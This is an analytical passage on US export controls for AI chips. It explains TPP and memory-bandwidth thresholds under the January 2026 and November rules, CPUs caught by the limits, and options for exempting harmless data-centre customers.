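TPP measures only arithmetic, not how fast a chip can fetch numbers from memory or exchange them with other chips. Memory speed matters most when a chip runs a finished model, because the chip has to read all the active parameters from memory to generate each token. A model with 70 billion active parameters stored at 8 bits requires reading 70 gigabytes per token, so a memory bandwidth of 6,500 gigabytes per second (GB/s) allows at most 93 tokens a second for one user. The arithmetic for those tokens takes about 1.3 × 10^13 operations per second, or 0.5% of the 8-bit peak of a chip with a TPP of 21,000. A service that answers many users at once can use each reading of the parameters for all of them, which uses much more of the chip's arithmetic capacity. Even so, a chip with faster memory can be far better at running models without having a higher TPP.

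The January 2026 rule limits memory bandwidth as well as TPP. For exports from the United States to users in China or Macau, BIS replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review, but only for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and total memory bandwidth below 6,500 GB/s. The chips must also have been on sale in the United States when the rule appeared. BIS names Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X as examples. The MI325X has a TPP of 20,919, according to National Law Review, which is just under the limit.

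Total memory bandwidth includes memory both inside and outside the processor's package. BIS also counts memory that the chip reaches by any other route, unless that traffic is already counted in the chip's interconnect bandwidth, the total rate at which data enters and leaves the chip. A maker therefore cannot exclude memory by moving it elsewhere on the board. An independent US laboratory must test a sample from every shipment and confirm the figures.

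Exporters must report the interconnect bandwidth, but the rule sets no ceiling on it. Fast connections between chips matter most in large training runs, so two types of chip that both meet the rule's ceilings can differ greatly in how well thousands of them work together. Officials can consider bandwidth in their case-by-case review, but exporters can't tell in advance how much would be too high.

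The rule also limits the aggregate TPP of a product that goes to China or Macau to 50% of what US customers have received of the same product. If a seller had delivered 400,000 H200s in the United States, it could apply to export up to 200,000, with an aggregate TPP of 3.2 billion. That is 264 times the amount at which a foreign data centre needs a licence to serve Chinese companies remotely. Because the limit depends on US sales, it does not correspond to any particular size of training run.

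The November rule uses TPP alone, so a group of chips with modest processing performance and fast memory can stay below the limit and still run large models well. The limit of 12 million TPP allows 571 chips with a TPP of 21,000 each, and at 6,500 GB/s per chip their combined memory bandwidth is 3.7 million GB/s. With a TPP of 5,000 and a bandwidth of 6,000 GB/s per chip, 2,400 chips would just fit within the limit and have nearly four times that combined bandwidth. A drafter who wants to limit running models as well as training them could require a licence above "12 million aggregate TPP or 3.7 million GB/s of total memory bandwidth".

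Adding more measures to the rule would not stop manufacturers from designing chips to fit it. After the United States introduced its first AI chip controls in October 2022, CSET reports, Nvidia disabled connections and processor cores on its chips to create versions for China, such as the A800 and H800. Intel did the same with some of its AI chips. Such redesigns are legal and tend to preserve whatever the rule does not measure. Better software can also raise a chip's real speed without changing any figure on its datasheet. A regulator cannot build these software gains into a fixed limit, but it can test chips on standard workloads and revise the limit when the results change.

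### Processors not built for AI

A central processing unit (CPU) is the general-purpose processor that runs a computer's ordinary software. CPU designers increasingly add units that multiply matrices, which speeds up AI work and raises the chip's TPP. CSET found that 13 of Intel's Xeon data-centre CPUs appeared to need an expedited licence for export to China. Tesla's D1 chip and three Prodigy CPUs from Tachyum appeared to need a full licence. CSET thinks BIS probably caught the CPUs by accident, because BIS had listed the kinds of chips it meant to control and did not include CPUs.

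The TPP of CPUs is also harder to calculate, because makers seldom publish a CPU's AI speed. CSET calculates that speed by multiplying the operations per core in each clock cycle by the number of cores and the clock speed, but a CPU has both a normal clock speed and a faster "boost" speed. An imaginary CPU with 96 cores that each perform 2,048 8-bit operations per cycle would have a TPP of about 3,900 at 2.5 billion cycles per second and about 5,500 at a boost speed of 3.5 billion. Whether it exceeds a licence threshold of 4,800 therefore depends on which speed is used. CSET uses the boost speed for all cores where the maker publishes one, and recommends that BIS set a standard method.

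The problem also affects limits on groups of chips if the CPUs fall under the same export-control entry as AI chips. A foreign data centre with 3,001 CPUs of TPP 4,000 each would exceed 12 million aggregate TPP if it rented them all to a Chinese engineering firm for crash simulations. Such simulations may hardly use the matrix units that account for most of the TPP.

Excluding all CPUs would be simple, but it would leave out chips that can run AI models. CSET notes that Alibaba Cloud advertises Xeon CPUs for this purpose and that Chinese companies could use imported CPUs for it, which would free their scarce AI chips for training. A narrower clause could exclude a CPU from the total only if "its matrix units are permanently disabled". CSET expects US designers to make such versions for China anyway, and Intel has already physically disabled an AI-related feature on an earlier CPU.

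### Exemptions and higher limits

Even if AI computing capacity could be measured perfectly, a limit on it would also apply to customers who are not training anything. Whether this is a mistake depends on the purpose of the limit. The Bureau of Industry and Security wrote the November rule to restrict both the training and the running of advanced models, and cited cyber-espionage and weapons development among the dangers. For that purpose, it makes sense for the limit to cover a large chatbot service. A legislature concerned only about new models would have no reason to restrict that service.

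A drafter can spare harmless users by exempting certain uses or by raising the limit for everyone. The table compares these two approaches for four hypothetical Chinese customers of foreign data centres. The higher limit, 60 million aggregate TPP, allows up to 3,789 H100s.

| Customer | Current limit, recommender systems exempt | Same limit, simulations also exempt | 60 million limit, no exemptions |
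|---|---|---|---|
| Ranks videos on 5,000 H100s | no licence | no licence | licence |
| Simulates the climate on 1,500 H100s | licence | no licence | no licence |
| Runs a chatbot on 1,500 H100s | licence | licence | no licence |
| Trains a language model on 3,000 H100s | licence | licence | no licence |

The higher limit is easier to apply because nobody has to find out what the customer is doing. But it does not cover the company in the last row, which could reach 10^25 FLOP in 97 days at 40% utilisation. Using exemptions instead would keep that company covered, provided the data centre can tell simulations from training.

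An exemption for "scientific research" would be too broad because it would cover training a model on protein sequences. In four days, a group of chips just under the current limit could reach 10^23 FLOP, the 2023 order's lower threshold for biological models. It would be safer to exempt "numerical simulation that does not train or run a machine-learning model", although this would leave out weather services that use such models for their forecasts.

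The existing exemption for recommender systems is unclear about customers with mixed workloads, so the text should also cover them. A drafter could write that exempt chips count towards the limit "for every hour in which they do other work". The data centre would then need records of each job, and the regulator would need the right to inspect them.

Harmless users without an exemption can still apply for a licence. BIS expected the January rule to add 100 applications a year and only 28.3 hours of paperwork in total. That seems far too low for applications that require customer lists, security descriptions and laboratory tests. A research group that needs 1,500 H100s for a week could easily spend longer on the application than on the computation. A general licence for short rentals, with a cap on TPP-hours, would suit such a group better. One week on 1,500 H100s comes to about 4 billion TPP-hours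 and allows only 3.6 × 10^23 FLOP at 40% utilisation, whatever the customer does with the chips.
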